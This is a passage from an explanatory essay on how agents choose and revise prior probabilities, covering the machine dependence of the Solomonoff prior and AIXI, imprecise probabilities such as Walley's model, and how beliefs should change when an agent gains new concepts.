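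While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident that deviating will lead to punishment. Even if the right lever would otherwise give the maximum reward every time, the expected value of trying it is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps pulling the left lever as long as the ordinary prior leads it to expect an average reward above 0.01.

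This dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with an interpreter of at most 7 bits. A 7-bit handicap causes a forecaster at most seven extra mistakes, but it can harm AIXI permanently. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI can then do worse than chance. If it earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing gets half of them right. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because it ignores any later loss of reward.

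The choice of machine also affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a Solomonoff prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the machines differ, and that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum if the measure uses certain machines.

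An agent can reduce its dependence on the machine by exploring more than its prior recommends. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average whatever machine it starts with. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions it believes are very likely to lose it reward or put it in danger. It also counts as successful if it falls into a trap and then earns the most reward still available, however little that is. Where a mistake would be irreversible, an agent therefore has to rely on its prior to recognize the danger, and it cannot safely test that prior by experiment.

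### Approximations may not converge

No program can compute K for every string, because no program can tell in general which other programs will eventually stop. A real agent has to approximate the Solomonoff prior, for instance by ending its search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the prior, who answer worries about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence and worries about computation by appealing to approximations, but the approximations need not converge.

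Neth's argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It starts with any prior p that a program can compute and builds a sequence one bit at a time, always adding the bit to which p assigns the lower probability, or a 0 if p assigns both bits 1/2. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But p never assigns the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern, and it assigns the infinite sequence a probability of zero. For example, if p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the construction produces only zeros, a pattern that another computable prior could learn almost immediately.

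Two approximations can therefore disagree about which sequences have probability zero, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give some probability to polarization, where shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement. If we accepted only approximations that agree about what is impossible, all of them would rule out some computable sequences in advance, so they would lose the appeal of the Solomonoff prior, which was that it could learn any computable pattern.

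This removes a guarantee of convergence, but it does not show that the approximations people would use diverge. Two computable priors still converge if they give positive weight to every hypothesis on the same list, even if the weights differ. But their designers would first have to agree on the list, and therefore on much of an ontology.

### Looking for a natural machine

Müller tried to find a distribution over machines that would not depend on anyone's choice. The machine built around the million coin tosses needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, while an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller therefore considered what happens when a universal machine reads random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different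 one, which produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be natural weights for the machines.

Müller proves that the set of all computers has no stationary distribution. The proof constructs an endless series of machines, each imitating the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters this series may never leave it. Müller compares the machines to a computer virus that runs slightly modified copies of itself.

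Some smaller sets of machines do have stationary distributions, but someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that symmetry cannot settle this choice. If one set has a stationary distribution, so does the set made by swapping certain outputs of every machine according to a fixed rule. Swapping outputs amounts to renaming the things that the strings describe, and Müller argues that every attempt to eliminate dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. Like Halpern and Koller's argument, this is plausible because a rule that ignores what the strings mean gives no basis for preferring one set of names.

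Another proposal is to accept only machines that can exchange programs with a standard machine using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over universal machines rather than choosing one, using a hyperprior (a prior over priors) that gives every machine some weight. Young proves that the result is always the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, whose first few random bits can, in effect, select which other machine it imitates. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is such an average. Averaging therefore yields the same class of priors as choosing one machine. The agent still has to choose the hyperprior's weights, which is the same difficulty that arose in averaging Bertrand's three answers.

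The hyperprior does help an agent learn from separate examples. Young shows that conditioning it on the examples has the same effect as switching to a machine that suits them better. If the hyperprior gives the process behind the examples weight h, the agent's total excess error stays below −log₂ h bits, so its average excess error per example approaches zero. When the goal is prediction, evidence can therefore correct a poor choice of weights, within the limits that apply to any forecaster.

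*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) favours hypotheses that are accessible from the agent's "information vantage point", meaning everything the agent already has available, and gives up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity. The paper gives the universal machine a second input containing the agent's software and data, and perhaps a copy of the web. For an agent with access to Shakespeare's plays, "Text of Hamlet" is a short program for the whole play. If the second input contains an interpreter for a better machine, programs for that machine become short too. The paper proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the agent lacks, apart from a constant that depends on the underlying machine.

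This explains why a well-equipped forecaster can largely ignore the choice of machine. But on this account, priors still depend on an agent's concepts, because the concepts are part of the vantage point. Two robots with different software libraries could therefore still disagree in Halpern and Koller's sensor puzzle.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn from experience alone which machine or vantage point to trust, because it must already favour some patterns over others before it can infer anything about the next problem from its past successes. Titelbaum makes a similar argument about concepts.

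## Does it help to replace single probabilities with sets of them?

All the rules discussed so far give each possibility a single probability. Norton blames this requirement for the paradoxes and thinks the principle of indifference itself is sound.

### A single degree of ignorance

Norton shows that symmetries can conflict even in very simple problems. Suppose an agent knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and the same formula turns it back into x, so an ignorant agent should have the same prior for both. Since the formula swaps the values below 1/2 with those above it, x has a probability of 1/2 of being below 1/2. But the quantity 1 − √(2x − x²) has the same properties, and its formula swaps the values below about 0.29 with those above. So x also has a probability of 1/2 of being below about 0.29, and the values between 0.29 and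 0.5 must have zero probability. Norton proves that two such symmetries together give zero probability to every part of the range from 0 to 1.

Norton also argues that an agent completely ignorant of a subject should be as confident in a claim as in its negation. He imagines a coded message about land and sea. In one code book the number 6 means "sea", and in another it means "not sea". The ignorant agent should have the same confidence in message 6 whichever book the sender uses, so it must be as confident in "sea" as in "not sea". The same goes for every other message that could be either true or false. Probabilities cannot meet this requirement, because "land and sea", "land only", "sea only" and "neither" would each need a probability of 1/2, and the four would add up to 2 instead of 1.

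Norton instead gives the same degree of belief, "I", to every proposition that could be either true or false. I lies somewhere between certainty and complete disbelief. It is not a number and is not additive, so A, B and "A or B" can all have it. The agent believes to degree I that the man of unknown nationality is French, whether or not it merges Ireland with Great Britain. It also believes to degree I that a cube has a short side, whether it thinks in lengths or areas.

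This removes the contradictions, but Eva argues that it leads to absurd choices. In his version of the cube factory, the agent is equally confident that a face has an area of 1 to 2 square feet and that it has an area of 1 to 4 square feet. If the agent holds a ticket that pays $1,000,000 in the first case, it would not pay even a cent to swap that ticket for one that pays the same in the second. Yet the second ticket wins whenever the first does, and in other cases too. This seems a decisive objection to using Norton's state to guide action. Norton himself says that the state resists Bayesian updating, so it is also unclear how the agent would leave it.

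### Declining to compare

Under Eva's own version of indifference, an agent without evidence should make no comparison between the cells of a partition. It should be neither more confident in one cell than another nor equally confident in them. Unlike equal confidence, this lack of comparison is not transitive. The agent can decline to compare "0 to 1 square feet" with either "1 to 2" or "1 to 4", while still being more confident in "1 to 4" than in "1 to 2".

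Eva adds the mild condition that if an agent is at least as confident in p as in q, it must be at least as confident in not-q as in not-p. He then proves that an agent with no evidence has only one permissible ordering, in which it is at least as confident in q as in p exactly when p logically implies q. This ordering escapes the paradoxes because a change of description leaves logical implications unchanged. It is also close to the "essentially entailment" that Halpern and Koller's theorem allows, so the agent starts with almost no opinions.

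Eva argues that such an agent can nevertheless learn, and that this is an advantage over sets of probabilities. In an example he takes from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth are. If the agent's probability for "all green" could be anything from 0 to 1, drawing a green marble leaves it anywhere from 0 to 1, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1. In Eva's model, the agent judges beforehand that "all green, and I draw green" is more plausible than "a tenth green, and I draw green". After drawing a green marble, it is therefore more confident in "all green" than in "a tenth green".

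Adding the same judgement to a set of probabilities would help, although Eva claims it would not. If p is the prior probability of "all green", the judgement requires p to be greater than (1 − p)/10, so p must be above 1/11. After one green marble, every prior in the set then gives "all green" a probability above 1/2, so the result comes from the extra judgement in both models.

The judgement can also bring back a preference between cells. Suppose the urn holds either marbles of a single colour, which could be any of ten, or equal numbers of all ten colours. If the agent makes Eva's judgement for every colour, each single-colour hypothesis must be more probable than a tenth of the mixed one. Adding these up makes "single colour" more probable than "mixed" before the agent draws anything, at least if its comparisons follow the rules of probability. But Eva's principle does not allow the agent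 to compare those two. His version of indifference describes ignorance consistently, but it does not determine which further judgements the agent should learn from.

### Walley's model

An agent that uses sets of probabilities can learn with fewer such judgements. Walley (1996) considers an agent drawing marbles from a closed bag without knowing which colours are possible. He proposes an invariance principle, under which the agent's conclusions from its observations should not depend on the categories it uses to describe them. For example, the agent should reach the same answer about the probability of red whether it sorts the other marbles into two colours or twenty.

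The imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies this principle. It uses the same family of priors as Laplace's rule. Let s be the total number of imaginary observations and t the share of them that are red. After N real observations, n of them red, the probability that the next marble is red is

(n + st)/(N + s).

Walley fixes s but includes a prior for every way of dividing the imaginary observations among the categories, so t can be anything between 0 and 1. The probability of red therefore lies between

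n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

Suppose 7 of 10 marbles drawn are red and s = 2. The probability that the next one is red is between 7/12 and 9/12, or about 0.58 and 0.75. Before any observations, n and N are both 0, so the probability that the first marble is red is between 0/2 and 2/2, which rules out no value from 0 to 1.

The number of categories does not appear in either formula. If the agent merges blue and green, their combined share of the imaginary observations can still be anything between 0 and 1, and the total is still s. Under a uniform prior, by contrast, each new category changes the answer.

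| Number of colours the agent distinguishes | Uniform prior | Walley's model with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.58 to 0.75 |

The interval's width also reflects how much evidence the agent has. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that with two categories the standard priors give a probability of 1/2 both before any observations and after 100 of each kind. In Walley's model with s = 2, those observations narrow the interval from [0, 1] to [0.495, 0.505].

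Walley's model can do this without violating Halpern and Koller's theorem because it is invariant only to how colours are grouped. The agent still assumes that it draws at random from a bag with fixed proportions, and it has definite opinions about combinations of draws. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two marbles will either both be red or both not be red. If the agent instead applied the model with "the first two match" and "the first two differ" as its basic categories, it would start with an interval from 0 to 1 for a match. The agent can learn something about the second marble from the first because it has these opinions about combinations.

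### Choosing s

The agent also has to choose s, which sets how fast it learns. The width of the interval is s/(N + s), so it takes s observations to halve the initial imprecision. The model turns into the overconfident Haldane prior as s approaches 0, and the agent stops learning as s grows without limit.

Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2, which makes the intervals wide enough to include the answers given by several standard statistical methods. This is sensible advice for a statistician, but the choice between 1 and 2 can affect decisions. After 7 red marbles in 10 draws, the lower limit on the probability of red is about 0.64 with s = 1 and 0.58 with s = 2. If a ticket that pays $1 for red costs 60 cents, an agent using s = 1 should buy it, while an agent using s = 2 cannot tell whether it is worth the price. Still, choosing one value of s for every grouping is a smaller commitment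 than choosing a grouping.

### When the agent cannot observe the categories directly

A more serious problem appears when observations can be mistaken. In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) suppose that an agent sees two objects of the first kind and none of the second. With s = 2 and perfect observation, the probability that the next object is of the first kind lies between 1/2 and 1. If there is any chance of mistaking either kind for the other, however small, the probability lies between 0 and 1, even after a million observations.

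The most extreme priors in the set cause this. Some of them put nearly all their probability on objects of the first kind being extremely rare, so an agent using them would treat every apparent sighting as an error. However much data the agent has, the set contains a prior extreme enough to have this effect. In another example, the agent sees 12 objects of the first kind and 23 of the second, and misidentifies objects 20% of the time. The probability that the next object is of the first kind reaches 1 only among priors that already gave that kind more than 0.99999, but the set includes those priors, so they determine the upper limit.

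In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) show that the problem extends beyond Walley's model. They start from Walley's proof that only the interval from 0 to 1 both treats all categories alike and stays the same when categories are regrouped. If an agent's set of priors contains every possible prior, no data will narrow that interval. Statisticians therefore use near-ignorance, in which the agent has no opinion about the next observation but has opinions about some other things, such as the combinations of draws above. Piatti and colleagues prove that near-ignorance also blocks learning about a quantity if the agent starts with no opinion about it and the probability of the data is above zero for every value of the quantity and varies smoothly with that value.

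Medical tests meet this condition. Suppose a doctor estimates what proportion of a population has a disease, using a test that sometimes gives false positives and false negatives. Any sequence of results is possible even if everyone is ill or nobody is. If the doctor starts with an interval from 0 to 1 for the proportion, the interval will still be 0 to 1 after any number of tests. With a single ordinary prior, a tiny error rate would have almost no effect on the doctor's estimate.

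This is a serious problem for an agent that develops its own ontology, because many of its concepts will be latent variables, quantities that it uses to explain its observations but cannot observe. The agent could learn about them if it excluded the extreme priors, for example by requiring every category to have a probability of at least 1%. But then an agent with two categories and one with fifty would start with different limits on their probabilities, and with more than 100 categories the requirement would be impossible to meet. Piatti and colleagues suggest that statisticians may have to give up both treating all categories alike and ignoring how they are grouped. *Possibilistic inferential models*, a 2025 review, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument, calling it completely unrealistic to expect data to turn complete ignorance into beliefs that are both precise and reliable.

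### Acting without a ranking

An agent that replaces a single probability with a set of them often can no longer rank its options by expected value. Suppose 7 of 10 marbles drawn were red and s = 2. A ticket that pays $1 if the next marble is red is then worth between 58 and 75 cents. The agent should buy it for 50 cents and refuse it for 80, but at 70 cents some priors in the set favour buying and others favour refusing. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes the general result that a set of forecasts produces only a partial ranking, so anyone who relies on it alone faces indecision.

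Under a rule called maximality, the agent may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. This permits both buying and refusing at 70 cents. A stricter rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means refusing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related rule to artificial agents, ranking plans by their lowest expected value over a set of models. The worst-case rule always produces a decision, but an agent that starts with an interval from 0 to 1 would refuse to pay anything for a ticket on red.

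A third possibility is to let the agent give more than one answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a set of probabilities by adding several small trained components to one language model. The system gives a single answer only if no other answer could rank higher under any member of the set. Otherwise, it returns every answer it hasn't ruled out. This works well for questions, where a person can choose from the list, but an agent deciding between actions has to pick one.

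Indecision can also cost the agent money. Suppose that before any draws, someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 for red, and then one that pays $1 for any other colour, each for 45 cents. Maximality permits the agent to refuse each ticket, and the worst-case rule requires it to refuse both if it considers them separately. But buying both guarantees a profit of 10 cents. An agent with a single probability for red would always buy at least one, because the probabilities of the two payouts add up to 1 and cannot both be below 0.45. An agent with a set can avoid refusing both by evaluating its choices as one plan, provided it knows both offers are coming.

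### Should an agent act on its best guess?

People who want to improve the distant future now disagree about whether agents should have imprecise beliefs at all. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that they often should. In his view, evidence and general principles such as simplicity narrow an agent's probabilities only to a range, and choosing a number within that range is arbitrary. *Permissive epistemology doesn't imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness* states the premise as "we shouldn't arbitrarily narrow down our beliefs".

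DiGiovanni's main example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an agent assigns this a range of probabilities, from 0.45 to 0.65, partly because about 34,000 people have signed a letter in favour of a pause. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, an agent that had instead assigned exactly 0.5 should now favour the pause. DiGiovanni thinks the agent with the range can reasonably still have no idea whether a pause would help, because the new evidence is so slight compared with everything the agent cannot weigh.

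The reply that the agent should average over the range brings back the problem with indifference if every value gets equal weight, because the result depends on which quantities the agent averages. Suppose the probability of an event is the product of two other probabilities, each between 0.5 and 1. The product is then between 0.25 and 1, with a midpoint of 0.625. If the agent instead takes the midpoint of each factor first, it gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

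DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to the Solomonoff prior. If many programming languages seem equally natural, an agent could keep a set of priors, one for each language, instead of picking one. This is more honest than a single choice, but the agent still has to decide which languages count as natural. If it includes every universal machine, the set will contain priors that predict blue emeralds.

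*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* questions whether arbitrariness is a good enough reason to give up precise numbers. It also argues that we should be more confident that we have some idea which acts are better for the world than that all of DiGiovanni's premises, which lead to the opposite conclusion, are true. For example, we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad. This is a good reason to reject very wide intervals about nuclear war, but not to prefer 0.55 to 0.56 when the considerations are more evenly balanced. Other critics object to maximality because it lets the least plausible prior in the set block a choice that is better under all the others. The same feature prevents learning in the medical test example.

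Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that almost everyone already accepts some imprecision, since nobody would say that the chance of rain is 0.50496847. The remaining question is how imprecise beliefs should be in a given case. A defender of precision could reply that people round their numbers only to save effort, but this is less convincing for an agent that starts from ignorance, because it has no exact number to round. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of an interval are somewhat arbitrary too, and claims only that an interval is less arbitrary than a single number.

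An agent with precise probabilities can always rank its options, but the ranking may depend on its ontology. If the ticket on red costs 65 cents after 7 red marbles out of 10, an agent with a uniform prior buys it if it distinguishes two colours (0.67) and refuses if it distinguishes three (0.62). With Walley's model, the evidence does not settle the choice for either agent. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent in this position can decide on other grounds, such as duties that do not depend on total consequences. The decision is then independent of the ontology only if those grounds are too. If the agent instead decides by a best guess from a uniform prior, whether it buys the ticket will again depend on how many colours it distinguishes.

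## How should beliefs change when an agent gains a new concept?

An agent that learns to distinguish more colours must assign them probabilities, and it already has probabilities for its old categories. Philosophers and economists use the term awareness growth for coming to consider propositions one had not conceived of before, whether by refinement or expansion. Bayesians largely agree on how to respond to new evidence, but they have no agreed rule for new concepts.

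### Why conditioning does not help

Conditioning rules out some of an agent's possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. An agent that thinks of a new possibility has ruled nothing out, and the new possibility has no earlier probability to scale up. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) describes what happens if the agent keeps its old probabilities anyway. They already add up to 1, so the new possibility gets 0, and conditioning can't raise a probability of 0, whatever the agent observes. Physicists who had treated general relativity this way would have given it a probability of 0 when Einstein published it, and no eclipse observation could have raised that probability.

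In a refinement, the finer cells can share the old cell's probability, but conditioning does not determine how.

An agent that has never thought of a possibility is in a different state from one that gives it probability zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event probability zero would bet everything they own against it. Someone unaware of the event has no opinion about it or its negation.

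### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. Let P be the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P⁺ its probabilities afterwards. For any two propositions A and B that it had already considered,

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and sunshine 0.4, and then realizes that it might be misty instead. One rule is to keep the ratio of rain to sunshine at 3 to 2, so if the agent gives mist 0.1, rain drops to 0.54 and sunshine to 0.36. If the agent instead splits rain into heavy and light rain, rain keeps its total of 0.6 and sunshine its 0.4. The rule does not determine how much probability mist should get, or how to divide the 0.6 between heavy and light rain.

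Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from running conditioning backwards. If the agent conditions its new probabilities on "rain or sunshine", it gets its old ones back. Like conditioning, the rule is attractive because it leaves alone whatever the agent has no reason to change. The decision theorist Richard Bradley, who adopted a version of it in 2017, argued that discovering that one's categories are too coarse is no reason to change one's confidence in them.

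### Three agents with the same concepts

Under ratio-keeping, an agent's probabilities depend on the order in which it learned its concepts, as with the colourful object. Suppose a cat, a dog or a fox has left tracks in the snow. Alice has always had all three concepts. Ben started with "cat" and "canine", and later learned to tell dogs from foxes. Cora started with "pet" and "wild animal", and later learned to tell cats from dogs. All three give their first categories equal probability. When they learn to divide a category, they keep the ratios between the old categories and split the divided category's probability equally between the new ones.

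| | First categories | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cat, dog, fox | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | Cat, canine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cora | Pet, wild animal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

They now have the same concepts and the same evidence, but a ticket that pays $1 if the animal was a fox is worth 25 cents to Ben and 50 cents to Cora. A trader could buy it from Ben for 30 cents and sell it to Cora for 45. Studying the tracks will not end the disagreement quickly. Ben's odds of a cat against a fox are 2 to 1, and Cora's are 1 to 2. If they agree on how probable the evidence is given each animal, it multiplies both odds by the same factor, so Ben's odds will always be four times Cora's.

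They could all start again and apply indifference to the three cells they now share, which would give each animal 1/3. But Ben's probability for a cat would then fall from 1/2 to 1/3 without new evidence, and the agreement would last only until one of them learned another distinction and recomputed. If agents recompute, their probabilities no longer depend on how they arrived at their ontology, but they still depend on which ontology they have.

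### The liberal, the singer and the coin

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that recomputing your probabilities can be reasonable. In one example, you give 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You had divided your confidence equally because you didn't know how common each view was, and you still don't, so you might now give each of the four views 1/4. The probability that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and its ratio to the probability that she is a conservative doubles, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

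One could object that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories and should share the liberals' 1/3. Pettigrew replies that political categories do not form a reliable hierarchy, since a movement can gain by getting people to treat it as a main category. This is a fair reply, but the example will convince only those who already accept indifference. If you next learned that there are three kinds of conservative, the same reasoning would return the probability that Jan is a liberal to 1/3.

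A case in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) is harder to dismiss. You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 1/2. You then realize there might be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" have to stay equally probable, the other tenant gets probability zero, and you can never come to believe he is the singer. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other gives the same result, because the landlord must stay as probable as Bob and as probable as "a tenant", which keeps those two equal.

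The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let "a tenant" become more probable. You might give each of the three people a probability of 1/3, which makes the probability of "a tenant" 2/3, since two of the three are tenants.

But Mahtani describes a second case with the same logical structure and the opposite answer. Someone will toss a fair ten-pence coin. You assign heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so "lion" gets 1/2 too. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time "heads" and "tails" should stay equally probable, and some of the probability of "lion" should move to "Stonehenge". In both cases you started with three propositions at 1/2, two of which seemed equivalent until you thought of a new possibility. A rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical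 relations between the propositions cannot give the right answer in both.

Mahtani concludes that you had attitudes to the new possibilities before you consciously thought of them. Meeting another tenant would hardly surprise you on your first visit to what looked like a shared house, but it would astonish you in a flat where you had often stayed and nobody had ever mentioned one. Your conscious probabilities could be the same in both situations, so something else must explain the difference in surprise.

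This is plausible for forgotten or overlooked possibilities, but Mahtani leaves open whether it extends to radically new concepts, which are the hardest case for an agent that builds its own ontology. The two cases also have a simpler explanation. Your 1/2 for heads depends on how coins behave when tossed, not on the engraving, whereas your 1/2 for the landlord depended on a wrong count of the people who might be singing. An agent that remembers why it chose a probability can check whether the new concept undermines that reason. This explains why the numbers alone are not enough, but if an agent set its prior by indifference, often its only reason was the number of cells.

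### When a new concept changes what counts as evidence

The rule can also fail when a new concept bears on an old question. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson) gives the example of someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He concludes that they are having an affair, but then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although he has seen nothing new.

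In Steele and Stefánsson's example of refinement, a cinema is showing a film in French or German that is either a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy. You already knew about the owner, so one could object that you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn the conclusion without the concept of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the genre.

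A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide the change into two steps, in which the agent first adds the new concept while keeping all the old probability ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc because nothing happens between the steps to explain the second. They also consider a weaker rule, which requires only that probabilities conditional on the old set of possibilities stay the same. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so this rule also keeps every old probability fixed and fails in the cinema case. They conclude that no general boundary separates the beliefs that awareness growth affects from those it doesn't.

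*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) shows how much of Bayesianism still applies when a new concept and new evidence arrive together. A patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient's new probabilities must be ones he could have reached by dividing C's 1/4 between the variants and then conditioning on the test results. If he divides it equally, A ends with 4/7, B with 2/7 and C1 with 1/7. Other divisions give A a probability from 1/2 to 2/3, but A is always twice as probable as B because the tests rule out no part of either.

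The rule allows almost any new beliefs if the evidence cuts across every old category. Suppose the doctor had said that all three diseases come in a mild and a severe form, and that the patient's is mild. The patient has no earlier opinion about how often each disease is mild, so the rule allows any new probabilities for A, B and C, as long as a disease he had given probability zero stays at zero. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. An agent that replaces its categories with ones that cut across them is in much the same position.

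### Matching old propositions with new ones

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) defends a different two-stage account. Before assigning any new probabilities, the agent works out which of its new propositions correspond to which old ones. It then keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the matched propositions. Roussos argues that reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like Mahtani's once the agent has matched propositions in this way.

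One way to apply the idea is to match the old "a tenant is singing" with the new "Bob is singing", because Bob was the only tenant you had in mind. Keeping the ratio between Bob and the landlord then leaves room for another tenant. In the coin case you would match the old "tails" with the new "tails", and treat the lion as a detail that you had wrong. Both answers come out right. But the match now does the work that the rule was supposed to do, and someone who matched the propositions differently would get different probabilities. Roussos leaves open how agents should choose a match, and proposes that they disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible. (Matching whole models, rather than single propositions, raises further problems of translation.)

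### What the arguments for conditioning support

Pettigrew extends six of the many arguments for conditioning to awareness growth, where an agent gains new concepts. These arguments agree about how to respond to new evidence, but Pettigrew finds that they support three different norms for awareness growth.

Some of the arguments for conditioning compare plans for responding to evidence. Before any evidence arrives, an agent can list what it might learn, plan a response to each item, and calculate each plan's expected utility or accuracy, and plans to condition do best. But an agent cannot list the concepts it might acquire, because it would need to have a concept already to think of it. Its old possibilities do not specify which concepts it will acquire, so it cannot calculate a plan's expected value. Under these arguments, an agent may therefore respond to a new concept in any way, a norm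 Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

Other arguments compare the agent's prior with all the probabilities it might adopt later. Unless the prior is a weighted average of those later probabilities, someone can offer the agent bets before and after its probabilities change that together guarantee it a loss. This requirement, the Weak Reflection Principle, does apply to new concepts, but it permits changes that have no justification. Suppose you assign probability 1/2 to Jan being on the left and 1/2 to Jan being on the right. You would lower "left" to 5/12 if you learned to distinguish socialists from communists, and raise it to 7/12 if you learned to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The principle allows both changes because they average out to 1/2. For almost any change an agent makes, we can invent a balancing change that it would have made in different circumstances.

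The strictest results come from arguments in which the agent judges new beliefs by their expected value under its old prior. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent stops caring how well it would do in them, and conditioning then has the highest expected value. A refinement rules nothing out, so keeping every old probability has the highest expected value, and Jan must stay at 1/3 for "liberal". Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism. In an expansion, however, the old prior does not cover all the possibilities and cannot be used to calculate an expected value, so these arguments also permit any new beliefs.

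Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict, and that it applies to an agent only while the agent's prior keeps what he calls normative authority. A new concept can remove that authority by making the agent realize that it would have chosen a different prior had it known all the possibilities from the start. Usually the prior loses authority over only some of the agent's beliefs. For example, learning about ordoliberals may lead you to reconsider your beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about the number of white rhinos left in the wild.

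An agent that gains a new concept sometimes has to change its existing probabilities. Suppose you think Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with probability 1/3 each, and then realize that she might be a leftist. At your old probabilities, you would pay £1 for a ticket that pays £3 if she is a liberal, and the same for tickets on centrist and conservative. If you buy all three, you break even if she holds one of those views and lose £3 if she is a leftist. You can lose money on these bets but can't make any, which is a good reason to move some probability to the new possibility.

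An agent that abandons its priors too freely also pays a price. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow goes from 0.2 in the morning to 0.6 in the afternoon without any new evidence. If you measure inaccuracy by squared error and add up the two times, your total is 0.8 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. Had you stayed at 0.4 all day, the totals would have been 0.72 and 0.32, so you would have done better in either case. Pettigrew replies that in the afternoon you can no longer choose what you believed in the morning, and that staying at 0.2 would have been worse than changing if it rains. That answers the charge of irrationality at the moment of change, but someone who designs an agent can choose its whole sequence of beliefs. (*Open-minded updatelessness* considers whether others could exploit an agent that revises its prior in this way.)

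On Pettigrew's view, no norm determines when an agent should stop relying on its prior. Some discoveries make the agent lose confidence in its prior and others do not, and on this view that is just a fact about the agent. Alice, Ben and Cora may therefore keep their probabilities or start again. If they start again, they still need a rule for choosing a prior.

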